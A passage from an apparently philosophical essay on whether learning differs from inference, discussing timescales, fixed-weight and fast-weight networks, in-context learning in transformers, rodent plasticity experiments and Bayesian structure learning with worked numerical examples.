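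A simulation by Kataoka and Doya (2026), in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, provides better evidence that the division can be real. Their network of spiking neurons sees handwritten digits, with a new digit every 20 time steps. Inference and plasticity both run at every step, but the step size is 0.1 for inference and 0.002 for plasticity. As a rough guide, a quantity that closes 10% of its remaining distance to a fixed target at each step covers 88% of the initial distance while one digit is in view, and a quantity that closes 0.2% per step covers about 4%. Kataoka and Doya expected the fast process to capture individual digits and the slow one to capture what the whole collection is like.

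After training, they froze the connections and showed the network new sequences. When the digit changed, the free energy of the first layer tended to jump and then fall again within a few steps. Inference had continued without plasticity, which would be hard to explain if inference and learning were a single process that we had divided arbitrarily. However, some slow changes also continued in the frozen network. The activity of the second layer still changed, and it tended to do so more slowly than that of the first, even though both layers had the same step sizes. Someone who sorted the network's changes by speed alone could easily have mistaken some of that activity for learning.

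### Ranking the parts of a network

A transformer in ordinary use has an even wider gap between fast and slow. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) ranks the parts of a network by update frequency, the number of times a part updates for each data point. If two parts update equally often but one needs the other's result, the one that supplies it ranks as faster. A transformer's attention blocks draw on information from elsewhere in the context, while its feedforward blocks apply the same trained weights at every position. The paper gives attention a frequency of infinity and the feedforward blocks a frequency of zero.

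Behrouz and colleagues call what happens in a transformer's context learning. They define memory as a change that an input causes in a network, and learning as the process of acquiring effective and useful memory. Neither definition mentions speed. If learning had to be the slow process, a transformer in use wouldn't learn, because one kind of block never changes and the other changes as fast as possible. They even describe a network's original training as in-context learning in which the context is the entire set of training data.

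Their ranking is useful for designing networks. They propose adding blocks with frequencies between the two extremes, so that the faster ones adapt quickly and the slower ones retain information longer, and they report promising results from one such network, Hope. But an update frequency measures only how often a part changes, not whether the changes amount to learning or follow Bayes' rule.

We also can't infer from it how fast the network's predictions change. In the idealised network that forecasts coin tosses, the attention blocks respond afresh to every toss, but each toss moves the forecast by a smaller fraction of the error than the one before. The thousandth toss would move it by only about a thousandth of the error. Judging by its forecasts, the network is accumulating evidence about a constant, much like the Kalman filter with q = 0. The timescale criterion assigns that work to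 slow processes, but here the fastest part of the network does it.

### What is left afterwards

Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A model can use what it stored in training and what is in its context, but nothing passes from the context into the weights. In both cases new information doesn't last, and this has little to do with how quickly it was taken in.

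This suggests testing for learning by carry-over instead of speed. A change would count as learning if it affected how the system handled later episodes, after the one that produced the change had ended. The two tests can give different results. One training example can alter a network's weights in a fraction of a second, and the alteration can affect everything the network does from then on. If someone added one coin toss a minute to a network's context for a week, the forecast could creep upwards over several days, but clearing the context would erase the change.

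Carry-over adds the persistence that was missing from the division between states and parameters, but the test needs refining, because estimates of states can carry over too. In the example where the weather had an 80% chance of staying the same from day to day, a wet reading on the first day also made rain more likely on the second. That is useful, but it would be odd to call it learning. We could require the change to help in episodes where the old state no longer matters. Without further readings, the first day's estimate would raise the probability of rain a week later to only 0.51, while what the observer had found out about the sensor would still be just as useful. But the influence of the old state fades gradually, so carry-over is a matter of degree, as speed is.

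We also have to decide where one episode ends and the next begins. Suppose a user gives a language model ten related puzzles in one conversation, and the first few help it solve the rest. That counts as carry-over if each puzzle is an episode, but not if the whole conversation is one. I find this less worrying than the similar problem with states and parameters, because clearing the context has a real effect, and we can check what the network can still do afterwards. But if the user saves the conversation and loads it into the next one, the improvement comes back without any change in the weights. The carry-over then depends on the network and the saved file together, as it would for a person with amnesia who kept a notebook.

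A stricter test that required learning to last would be wrong about people. If a student works out a rule and a blow to the head then erases her memory of the past hour, most of us would say that she learned the rule and lost it. It seems fairer to ask whether the change would have lasted if nothing had interfered. For the student, that depends on what brains normally do with a newly discovered rule. The answer is less clear for the network, because people routinely clear its context. Whether that counts as interference depends on whether the context is part of the network's memory or just something it reads.

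## Does learning require a change in connections?

If learning requires a change in connections, a network's memory is its weights, and the context is input. A change in activity alone is then only inference, so a transformer in ordinary use never learns from its context. An engineer can easily apply this test by comparing the weights before and after, without needing to know what model the network uses, time its changes or decide where one episode ends.

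Neuroscientists have good reasons to look for learning in synapses, the connections between neurons. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, examined the motor cortex of mice that practised pressing a lever over several days. Dendritic spines, the small bumps on which a neuron receives signals, grew larger, and new ones formed. Both changes were weaker when the researchers used light to switch on an inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that helps synapses strengthen. This fits Friston and Parr's view that the brain's connections hold what it has learned.

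In machine learning, the division follows from how engineers work. In a recurrent network, activity at each step depends partly on the network's activity at the step before. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain that the weights of such a network, like those of a transformer, usually stay fixed after training, and only the activity carries information from one step to the next.

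### Learning procedures in fixed networks

In 1943, when artificial neural networks were first proposed, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested that loops of activity could stand in for what they called alterable synapses. Cotter and Conwell proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990) that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate algorithms that learn by changing weights. Their theorem covers most networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. As an example, they converted a network that learns through backpropagation into one whose weights never change. Backpropagation is the standard training method, which works by passing errors backwards through the network.

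A small example shows how such a conversion can work. Suppose a network has to discover what number to multiply its input by, and the right answer happens to be 3. An ordinary network could have a single connection of strength w. It predicts w × x for an input x, sees the correct output y, and then changes the connection:

new w = w + 0.5 × (y − w × x) × x

If w starts at 0 and the first example is x = 1, y = 3, the error is 3 and w becomes 1.5. The example x = −1, y = −3 then raises it to 2.25, and another x = 1, y = 3 raises it to 2.625.

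A second network can store the multiplier as the activity, a, of a unit instead of as the strength of a connection. This unit has a connection to itself of strength 1, so it keeps its value from one step to the next. Other units multiply a by x, subtract the result from y to get the error, and send half the error times x back to the unit that stores a. (Groups of ordinary units can approximate the multiplication.) On the same examples, a goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and the predictions match the first network's at every step. If the correct multiplier changes to −2, a will move towards −2 with no change in the connections.

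The second network's fixed connections contain the rule for learning, and its activity contains what it has found out. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) designed networks that work this way and compared the recurrent signals that store the knowledge to short-term memory.

Engineers don't have to work out the wiring by hand. According to Irie and Gershman, Sepp Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell showed in 2001 that ordinary training could produce it. They used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network with internal cells that update as follows:

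new cell value = r × old cell value + i × z

Here r, i and z depend on the current input and the network's recent activity. When r is 1, the cell keeps its old value and adds a correction, much as the unit in the small example does. Hochreiter and colleagues trained the network on many different functions, so weights that suited only one would not be enough. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. After training, its weights were fixed, and it could still fit a new function from examples.

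Irie and Gershman point out that predicting text has the same form. A language model predicts the next word, then receives the actual word as feedback on its prediction. They therefore see in-context learning as neither magical nor specific to transformers.

The conversion is a problem for the view that learning must change connections. Most people would say that the network with the adjustable connection learns to multiply by 3. The fixed network gives the same predictions because it computes the same error and makes the same correction. If only the first network learns, no test of what the networks do could show which one is learning.

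A procedure can count as learning even if an earlier process built it. A defender could object that the network did its learning in training, when its fixed weights were set, and now just runs what it learned. Irie and Gershman suggest comparing the training of such a network to evolution, which shaped the molecular machinery that animals use to learn. We still say that a rat in a maze learns, and doesn't only infer, even though evolution shaped the machinery it uses.

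The defender's better reply is that where a system stores what it has learned matters even if its behaviour doesn't reveal it. Two computers can give the same answers when one has saved a file to disk and the other holds it in working memory, but only the first still has the file after the power is turned off. Similarly, if activity in both networks stops, the first still has its connection of 2.625, while the second is back at 0. This reply applies to animals only if brains divide the work between connections and activity in a similar way.

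### Improvement across sessions and adaptation within them

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain can learn from a reward without first changing its connections. Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards which actions to take. On the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine drives this by adjusting connections after each reward. Wang and colleagues suggested that in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, these adjustments build up slowly over many tasks and produce a second learning algorithm. This algorithm runs entirely in the activity of the prefrontal network and can respond to each new reward at once.

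The support for this came from simulated networks. In one simulation, a trained network made 100 choices between two options with unknown chances of reward. As rewards came in, its pattern of activity moved towards one of two end points, depending on which option paid better. If the chances were close, the activity sometimes first moved towards the wrong end point, then reversed when later rewards contradicted the early ones. In another simulation, the odds changed often at some times and rarely at others. When the researchers inhibited the two units whose activity best tracked this volatility, the network adapted more slowly. The network's activity was controlling its learning rate, which an engineer would normally set for the training algorithm. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link between this sort of training and Bayesian inference,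 in which the training gives the network a prior over tasks.

These simulations show that the arrangement can work, but the programmers held the weights fixed. Hattori and colleagues looked for a similar division in mice. Each mouse licked left or right for a drop of water. The chance that a spout would receive a new drop was 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175, and the chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. A mouse could improve in two ways. Within a session it could move to the side that had recently given more water, and over many sessions it could come to rely more on recent rewards when choosing.

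For comparison, they trained five recurrent networks on the same task. The weights stayed fixed for all 500 trials of a session and changed only between sessions, so any adaptation within a session had to come from changes in the networks' activity. Both the networks and the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards. Unlike the mice, the networks also learned to alternate sides, which helps in this task because an uncollected drop stays at the spout.

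The researchers then blocked plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change, in the mice's orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal area whose neurons track the value of options. In five mice, light switched on the CaMKII inhibitor for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive sessions. Five littermates without the inhibitor served as controls. The groups performed about equally well for the first five days. After that, the mice with the inhibitor were slower to start using recent rewards and chose the better side less often. Recordings showed normal firing rates in the treated neurons, so the treatment probably hadn't just made them unhealthy.

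The researchers let another five mice become experts without interference, then blocked plasticity in every other session. This had no detectable effect. The mice still followed the rewards from trial to trial, even though the synapses in this area could not strengthen in the usual way.

Silencing the neurons had a very different effect. In six expert mice, light suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex before about 13% of their choices. On those trials, the mice largely stopped using recent rewards and fell back on a habitual preference for one side.

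The experiments indicate that improvement across sessions depended on plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, while adaptation within a session depended on the area's activity but not detectably on its plasticity. The experiment used only five mice, so it could have missed a small effect. The inhibitor also acted in just one area, so synapses elsewhere might have changed from trial to trial.

After a trial in which the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced, the mice largely went back to using recent rewards. This makes it less likely that ongoing activity there was the only record of those rewards, because silencing should have erased such a record and forced the mice to rebuild it. Hattori and colleagues think that other regions help to maintain the values. The orbitofrontal cortex may therefore use a record kept elsewhere in the brain, possibly in synapses.

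Even if the two mechanisms were perfectly separate, we would still have to decide what to call them. Hattori and colleagues call both of them reinforcement learning. A defender of the storage criterion would say that an expert mouse *infers* which side currently gives more reward, using a procedure it learned over many sessions. The experiment fits both descriptions, but unlike the simulations, it gives the defender evidence that the distinction between activity and connections matters in an actual brain.

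### Synapses that change for seconds

Hattori and colleagues couldn't rule out that an expert mouse might keep track of recent rewards partly through changes in its synapses. Their inhibitor doesn't block short-term plasticity, in which recent signals briefly strengthen a synapse (facilitation) or weaken it (depression) by changing how much neurotransmitter it releases.

Some longer-lasting changes also start quickly. Irie and Gershman discuss AMPA receptors, the proteins that carry most fast excitatory signals between neurons. Stimulating two connected neurons together can strengthen these receptors' response within seconds, fast enough in principle to help with working memory. Irie and Gershman suggest that brains could use such changes to hold short-term information, while slower changes in another type of receptor control how the fast ones occur. They say this proposal is speculative.

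Short-term plasticity is awkward for the storage criterion because it changes connections but serves a function that the criterion assigns to activity. Suppose someone keeps a phone number in mind for ten seconds. Under the criterion, she has only inferred something or kept it active if a group of neurons holds the number by continuing to fire, but she has learned it if the neurons fall silent and the number survives in a few facilitated synapses. She might dial equally well in both cases, forget the number equally soon, and be unable to tell which had happened.

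We could avoid this result by counting only long-lasting changes to connections as learning. Learning would then depend partly on how long a change lasts, not just on where it occurs. People who locate learning in connections may already mean this, since the brain seems to store information in synapses for years. But then changes to connections matter because they usually last, and we have no more reason to call a brief change in a synapse learning than an equally brief change in activity.

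### A list or a matrix

In artificial networks, it can be unclear whether a number is a connection strength or part of the network's activity. For each item in the context, a transformer's attention block computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It computes a third list, the query, from the item the network is currently processing. The block scores each key by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the query and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the block outputs the average of the values, weighted by those fractions.

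If we leave out the softmax, the output is simply each value times its score:

output = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … + vₙ(kₙ · q)

Every term contains the query q, so we can take it outside the sum:

output = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ) q = Wq

The symbol ᵀ means that the key is written as a row, so vkᵀ is a table of every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. Adding these tables gives a single matrix, W, which doesn't depend on the query.

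Suppose the keys (1,0) and (0,1) have values 3 and 5, and the query is (0,1). A program that stores both pairs in a list scores the first key 0 and the second 1, so it outputs 3 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. Another program stores only W, which starts at (0,0). It adds 3 × (1,0) when the first pair arrives and 5 × (0,1) when the second does, so W becomes (3,5). Multiplying W by the query also gives 5. The two programs give the same output for every query, but the second can discard each pair after using it to update W.

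W multiplies an input to give an output, just as the weights of a one-layer network do. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that this simplified attention is formally equivalent to a type of network from the early 1990s. In the older design, a slow network trained by gradient descent rewrites the connections of a second network as the input arrives. These rewritten connections are called fast weights.

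Schlag and colleagues also replaced the rule for rewriting them. Simply adding each new pair causes trouble when a key comes up again with a different value. Their alternative first looks up the value that W currently gives for the key, then adds a correction in proportion to the difference. With a full correction, the two rules work like this:

| New pair | W if the program adds every pair | W if it corrects the error |
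|---|---|---|
| key (1,0), value 3 | (3,0) | (3,0) |
| key (0,1), value 5 | (3,5) | (3,5) |
| key (0,1), value 7 | (3,12) | (3,7) |

The second rule is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960 for training networks. It has the same form as the learning step in Rao and Ballard's vision network, but here it runs inside a network whose trained weights are all fixed.

By the storage criterion, the program with the list infers and the program with the matrix learns, although their outputs never differ. We could avoid classifying them differently by calling W a hidden state instead of a set of weights. Irie and Gershman introduce these systems as recurrent networks whose hidden state is a matrix, and say that we can also interpret the matrix as synaptic weights that change over time.

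The equivalence is exact only without the softmax, which standard transformers use. With the softmax, the query (0,1) gives the two keys fractions of 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is 4.46 instead of 5. The difference matters more as the context fills up. If a third pair has the key (0.6,0.8) and the value 10, the output without the softmax is 13, whether the program keeps a list or a matrix, because the new key overlaps with (0,1). With the softmax, the network can use a longer query, such as (0,20), to pick out the best match, and the output is 5.09. No matrix of fixed size can do this for a list that keeps growing. Irie and Gershman report that standard transformers are still much better than fast-weight networks at retrieving precise details from the context.

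### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that also covers ordinary attention. In a transformer block, an attention layer passes its output to a feedforward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the output of the attention layer for a query when the context is absent, and a′ the output for the same query when the context is present. They looked for a change in the weights, ΔW, that would have the same effect as the context:

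(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

The smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. We can check the formula by multiplying ΔW by a. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the result is W(a′ − a), which is what the context contributed. The change is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of low-rank update, because every row is a multiple of the same row, aᵀ.

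For example, let W be the single row (1,1), and suppose that for some query, attention outputs (1,0) without the context and (1,2) with it. With the context, W gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The context adds (0,2) to the attention output, and W maps that addition to 2. Since ‖a‖² is 1, ΔW is 2 × (1,0) = (2,0), and the new weights are (3,1). Applied to (1,0), they also give 3, so the new weights produce the same output without the context as the original weights did with it.

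The theorem needs few assumptions. The attention output without the context must not be zero, because the formula divides by its squared length, and the next step must start by multiplying that output by a weight matrix. Many changes to the weights are possible, and the formula gives the unique smallest one. Most transformers also have skip connections, which carry the attention output past the feedforward network and add it afterwards. These require a second change, which adds a′ − a to the block's final bias. Each block in a stack needs its own pair of changes. In a ten-layer transformer that had learned to fit straight-line relationships, the outputs with the context matched the outputs with the altered weights to about one part in a million.

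If the context arrives one item at a time, the formula gives a series of weight changes. Dherin and colleagues write these as steps of gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, because any series of additions to the weights can take that form. In a simplified case with linear attention and specially chosen weights, the steps add up to one step of ordinary gradient descent on the squared error over the examples. In an experiment with a standard transformer, they gave one copy of a trained network some examples in its context and trained the weights of another copy on the same examples. Both copies' errors fell in a similar way, and the weight changes from the formula pointed in much the same direction as those from training.

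### Has anything changed?

One reading of these equivalences is that whether a system meets the storage criterion depends on how we describe it. *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks* (Cotter and Conwell, 1993) showed that variable weights can be kept outside a network and supplied to it as inputs. Whether those numbers count as connections or inputs then depends on where we draw the network's boundary. Similarly, we can describe linear attention as storing either a list of past items or a matrix of weights. Dherin and colleagues extend the point to transformers with a softmax, since for any query, some change to the weights would have the same effect as the context. If it is arbitrary whether we say the evidence changed the activity or the weights, it is also arbitrary whether we say the network learned.

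On the opposite reading, Dherin and colleagues have only described the same computation in another way. No stored weight changes when the network reads its context, and nothing remains once the context is gone. They say that the alternative computation is "never performed on the hardware". Someone reading a phone number off a card gives the same answer as someone who has memorised it, so the same answer doesn't show that the reader's memory has changed.

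The second reading of their theorem is more convincing. We need a′ to calculate ΔW, so the network must process the context before we can work out which weights would have made the context unnecessary. The change also depends on the query. In the example, suppose a second query gives (0,1) without the context and (1,1) with it, so the block should pass on 2. Without the context, the weights (3,1) that worked for the first query give 1, the same as the original weights. Removing the context and keeping the altered weights would therefore lose the context's entire effect on the second query.

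The theorem is also too general to be evidence of learning. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. Even a context full of wrong answers, which makes the network's predictions worse, is equivalent to a weight change. The comparison with ordinary training is better evidence that the network does something like learning, but that evidence comes from the improvement in its predictions, which we could have measured without translating the context into weights.

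Linear attention is a harder case for the storage criterion. The matrix (3,5) exists before any query arrives, works for all queries, and can be the program's only record of the pairs, so calling it a set of weights is more than a figurative way to describe a list. The defender could insist that only the slow weights, which training sets, are real connections. But W multiplies its input just as they do, and differs mainly in that the program resets it to zero when a new sequence begins. The defender is then relying on how long the change lasts, as with facilitated synapses.

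An outside procedure can turn a context into a lasting change of weights. Dherin and colleagues calculated the separate weight changes for up to 100 queries with the same context, then found the single change that best matched them all. In a one-layer transformer, this fixed change also worked for queries outside that set, and it worked better the more queries they used to calculate it. Adding it to the stored weights and deleting the context would leave the network with most of the improvement. The network would then have learned by the storage criterion, but only because the procedure changed its stored weights, which reading the context never does.

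## Does learning require new hypotheses?

Under the remaining proposal, a system learns only when it starts to assign probability to a possibility that its prior ruled out, and any other change is inference. Where the system stores the change and how long it lasts don't matter.

### What Bayes' rule cannot add

The box with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows why someone might think learning requires new hypotheses. Suppose a coin drawn from the box lands tails ten times in a row. Bayes' rule gives odds of nearly ten million to one that it is the fair coin, because the other coin would almost never do this. But a fair coin would do it only once in 1,024 tries, so most people would begin to suspect that the box held a third coin, with tails on both sides.

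An observer whose prior covers only two coins can't reach that suspicion by updating. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. The observer has to think of the third coin in some other way, and then decide how probable it was before the tosses, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine. If that prior is 1% and the rest is split evenly between the other two coins, the ten tails raise the third coin's probability to 95%. If it is 0.01%, they raise it to only 17%.

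Much of structure learning consists of choosing among existing hypotheses, even though it seems an obvious place to find new ones. *Structure learning in action* gives the example of a barometer, whose readings go together with storms. The example has four candidate structures for how air pressure, the barometer and storms depend on one another, and structure learning means finding which fits the data best. Once the pressure is known, the barometer doesn't help to predict storms, so the data favour a structure that links the two only through the pressure. A learner whose prior covers all four structures can reach this conclusion by Bayes' rule, so by the strict criterion it has inferred the structure rather than learned it.

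Friston and Parr point out that the space of possible models is hard to specify or explore. A learner can start with a model that is too large and prune it, or start with a small one and expand it.

### Spare slots

Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, combined growth with pruning. Their simulated agent observed animals with three features: big or small, grey or colourful, and wings or gills. The eight possible kinds included the hawk (big, grey, wings) and the sturgeon (big, grey, gills). The agent had a slot for each kind, which held the probability of every feature. In the first simulation, seven slots were filled in and the sturgeon's was blank, meaning that it gave all features about equal probability.

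A blank slot can become the most probable one because it never gives an animal's features a very low probability. Suppose each known animal has each of its usual features with probability 0.95, all eight slots start out equally probable, and a sturgeon appears. The hawk slot matches two of the sturgeon's three features, so it gives them a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045. The blank slot gives them 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. By Bayes' rule, the blank slot then has a probability of 0.47, and the three closest animals have 0.17 each. If a hawk appears instead, the hawk slot has a probability of 0.79 and the blank slot 0.12.

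The agent then updates its counts as the observer with the rain sensor did. If the blank slot started with a count of 1 for each feature, its probabilities of "big", "grey" and "gills" each rise from 0.5 to 0.59. If the other slots' counts are large enough that their feature probabilities barely change, the agent assigns the once-blank slot a probability of 0.60 when it sees the next sturgeon.

Smith and colleagues' agent got no feedback about which animal it was seeing. It first reached 100% accuracy on sturgeons after around 50 exposures to the eight animals. Learning was harder when more slots started blank. When the agent had to learn all four birds, it did well in six of eight runs but missed a concept in the other two, for instance by treating most parrots as hawks. When all eight slots started blank, its accuracy averaged 81%. In another test, the agent already knew seven animals and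 saw only those for 80 trials. The spare slot stayed unused until a hawk, the eighth animal, appeared.

Smith and colleagues call this process "effective" model expansion because the agent starts using one of its eight existing slots rather than adding a new one.

### Pruning a model

After expanding its model, the agent can use Bayesian model reduction to find out which slots it needs. The agent has to fit only the full model and can then calculate how well simpler versions would have done.

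In the coin example, the fair-coin model simplifies the model with a Beta(2,2) prior by fixing the bias at 0.5. To compare them, we divide the height of the posterior curve at 0.5 by the height of the prior curve there. After eight heads and two tails, the heights are 0.70 and 1.5, so the tosses are 0.47 times as probable under the fair-coin model as under the other. This agrees with the earlier direct comparison of the two models. After five heads and five tails, the ratio would be 1.96, and the observer would do better to fix the bias at 0.5 than to treat it as unknown.

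Smith and colleagues' version compares a model that uses all eight slots with models that use fewer. If the comparison favors a smaller model, the agent can reset the surplus slots to blank and use them for new animals later. They ran 100 simulations for each number of animals, starting with blank slots and showing each animal 250 times.

| Animals shown | Runs that kept the right number | Most common number kept |
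|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 7 |
| 6 | 69 | 6 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |

With only two animals to learn, the agent spread each one over several slots and never merged those slots. When the researchers gave it the correct features for every slot, it kept the right number of slots in every run, so the errors probably came from what it had learned about the animals and not from the pruning.

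Neither process is learning by the strict criterion, because pruning removes possibilities and filling a slot changes the counts for a possibility that was there from the start.

### Ducks, geese and ostriches

Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision*, raise a similar objection to spare slots. They argue that model expansion is really parameter learning in a fixed space, and that moving a hypothesis from "latent" to "explicit" only changes its label. They then try to prove that any agent with a fixed space will get into trouble.

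The proof begins with a definition of representation. The world contains categories, such as ducks, and each category has instances, such as particular ducks. A hypothesis *represents* a category if it is the agent's most probable hypothesis for every instance of that category. Real classification is less reliable than this, but Rutar and colleagues say that their conclusions don't depend on the simplification. There are two ways for representation to fail:

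- *Category conflation*: one hypothesis represents two different categories. An agent might take ducks and geese to be the same kind of bird, which Rutar and colleagues call a "guck".
- *Cognitive blindness*: no hypothesis represents a category. An agent that knows only flamingos, geese and swans might take an ostrich for any of them, depending on the distance and the light.

Now suppose that the world has more categories than the agent's model has hypotheses. If no hypothesis represents a given category, the agent is blind to that category. If every category has a hypothesis, at least two categories must share one, and the agent conflates them. An agent with three hypotheses in a world with four kinds of bird will therefore have at least one of these problems, whatever it observes.

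People get into these situations too, but Rutar and colleagues point out that people also get out of them. A child eventually discovers that ducks and geese are different, and an explorer who meets an ostrich can form a new category of bird. Rutar and colleagues call this "structure learning proper" and define it as a change from one generative model to another that Bayesian parameter updating alone can't explain.

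Rutar and colleagues list ten such changes. A learner can add, remove, merge or split variables or the values a variable takes, and can add or remove a causal connection. A child who learns about bacteria adds a variable, while a headmaster who learns that a fist bump is a greeting adds a value to an existing variable. A person who concludes that watering doesn't affect the colour of aloe vera removes a connection. Rutar and colleagues suggest conditions that might trigger each change, but leave open which of these conditions people actually use.

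### Are there more categories than hypotheses?

The proof is valid, so its soundness depends on the premise that the categories outnumber the hypotheses. Rutar and colleagues defend this premise by listing what a person has to learn in a lifetime, including animals, tools, songs and faces. Even if evolution had supplied enough slots for all of these, people would need more for the things they keep inventing and discovering, such as bitcoin and the neutrino.

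The premise is plausible for a model that has one slot per category, but models can also combine variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A continuous variable has infinitely many values, so an observer with a Beta(2,2) prior over a coin's bias already considers infinitely many possible biases.

An infinite hypothesis space can still exclude some patterns. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses, the observer with the Beta(2,2) prior still puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.5, because every hypothesis in the model treats the tosses as independent once the bias is known. Rutar and colleagues' worry still applies in this form, but the problem is the kinds of pattern the model can express rather than the number of its hypotheses.

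It is also unclear how to count categories. If any group of birds is a category, ten birds make 1,023 categories, and nobody needs a concept for each. Overlapping categories are another problem. If one hypothesis represents birds, it is the most probable hypothesis for every bird, including every duck, so by the definition it also represents ducks. Someone who knows that a duck is a bird would then count as conflating the two. The definitions work only if the categories don't overlap, or if the model has separate variables for "bird" and "duck".

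The premise is probably true of people too, since a finite brain, however good at structure learning, is likely to represent fewer categories at any moment than the world contains. According to Rutar and colleagues, people differ in that they don't stay stuck. But an agent with fixed slots can also escape from a particular confusion if it resets a slot that it no longer needs. Rutar and colleagues set model reduction aside because making a model smaller can't raise the total number of slots. They are right about that, but nobody has the figures needed to tell whether the total is too small for a human life. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the number of slots in advance, and suggest that evolution might set it in animals.

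Even if its premise is true, the proof doesn't establish the strict criterion. It would show only that an agent with a fixed hypothesis space can't learn everything, and such an agent could still learn a great deal. Rutar and colleagues themselves call parameter updating a kind of learning.

### Always room for another cause

Another reply is to give the agent a prior that never runs out of slots. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, describe the best-known example, the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, and each one either joins an occupied table or takes a new one. The customers are observations, and the tables are the hidden causes or categories that produced them. For the nth customer the probabilities are

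joining a table with m customers: m / (n − 1 + α)

taking a new table: α / (n − 1 + α)

The concentration parameter α controls how likely each observation is to have a new cause. If α is 1 and ten observations have arrived, the probability that the eleventh has a new cause is 1/11. After a thousand observations, the probability for the next one is 1/1,001. It never reaches zero, so the expected number of causes keeps growing, though slowly, from about 2.9 after ten observations to 7.5 after a thousand.

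Suppose an agent with this prior has seen four flamingos, three geese and three swans, and now sees an ostrich. The ostrich's appearance has a probability of 0.001 under each familiar kind, and 0.05 under a new kind, averaged over everything a new kind of bird might look like. The prior probability is 10/11 that the bird belongs to a familiar kind and 1/11 that it belongs to a new one. By Bayes' rule, the agent concludes with probability 0.83 that the bird belongs to a new kind. Psychologists use similar priors to model how animals in conditioning experiments decide that something new is causing what they observe.

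Rutar and colleagues accept that such models can expand, but have two reservations. The first is that, as far as they know, the method can't discover new variables or causal connections, so it could add ostriches to the kinds of bird but couldn't add bacteria to a child's picture of illness. They may be too pessimistic about new variables. Gershman and Blei also describe the Indian buffet process, a prior that lets the number of hidden factors grow, and a factor that can influence every observation is much like a new variable. Rutar and colleagues' second reservation is that the method changes a model to predict future observations better, whereas people may also want informative explanations.

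A defender of the strict criterion can object more basically that an infinite prior is still fixed in advance. Before the ostrich appeared, the new table had a probability of 1/11, and the prior already covered everything a new kind of bird might look like. Opening the table moved probability towards a possibility the model had always contained.

The mathematics supports the defender. Gershman and Blei show that the probability of a seating plan doesn't depend on the order in which the customers arrive. When α is 1, the probability that the first two customers share a table and the third sits alone is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. The probability that the first sits alone and the other two share a table is also 1/6. The agent could receive all its observations at once and reach the same posterior without adding a cause at any point, so the table seems to be new only because we describe the process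 one customer at a time.

### Latent and explicit hypotheses

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition: What's Built in After All?*, argues that if even an infinite prior isn't enough, nothing could be. She separates two hypothesis spaces. The *latent* space contains every hypothesis a learner could represent, and the *explicit* space contains those it is considering. Her analogy is a typewriter with unlimited paper. The latent space is every document someone could type on it, including *The Tempest*, and the explicit space is the pile of pages typed so far. Typing a page matters because people can then read, edit or burn it, but it doesn't change what the typewriter can produce.

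Suppose a learner could add something to its latent space. An explanation of how it did so would have to describe some process or rule. But that rule would determine which additions are possible, so it would define a larger latent space that was there from the start. A typewriter with replaceable keys can produce Russian poems, but only because its design already allowed for Cyrillic keys. Perfors concludes that either new hypotheses appear arbitrarily, with no explanation, or learning never adds to the latent space. In her view, learning consists of both bringing hypotheses into the explicit space and testing them. She uses the distinction between latent and explicit spaces to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that people can't acquire concepts by testing hypotheses, because they already need the concepts to state the hypotheses.

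Her argument also applies to structure learning proper. If people add and split variables according to rules, the models those rules can produce form a fixed latent space. A statistician could in principle put a prior over all of them and describe every change as Bayesian updating. Whether updating alone can explain a change therefore depends on how large a model we start with.

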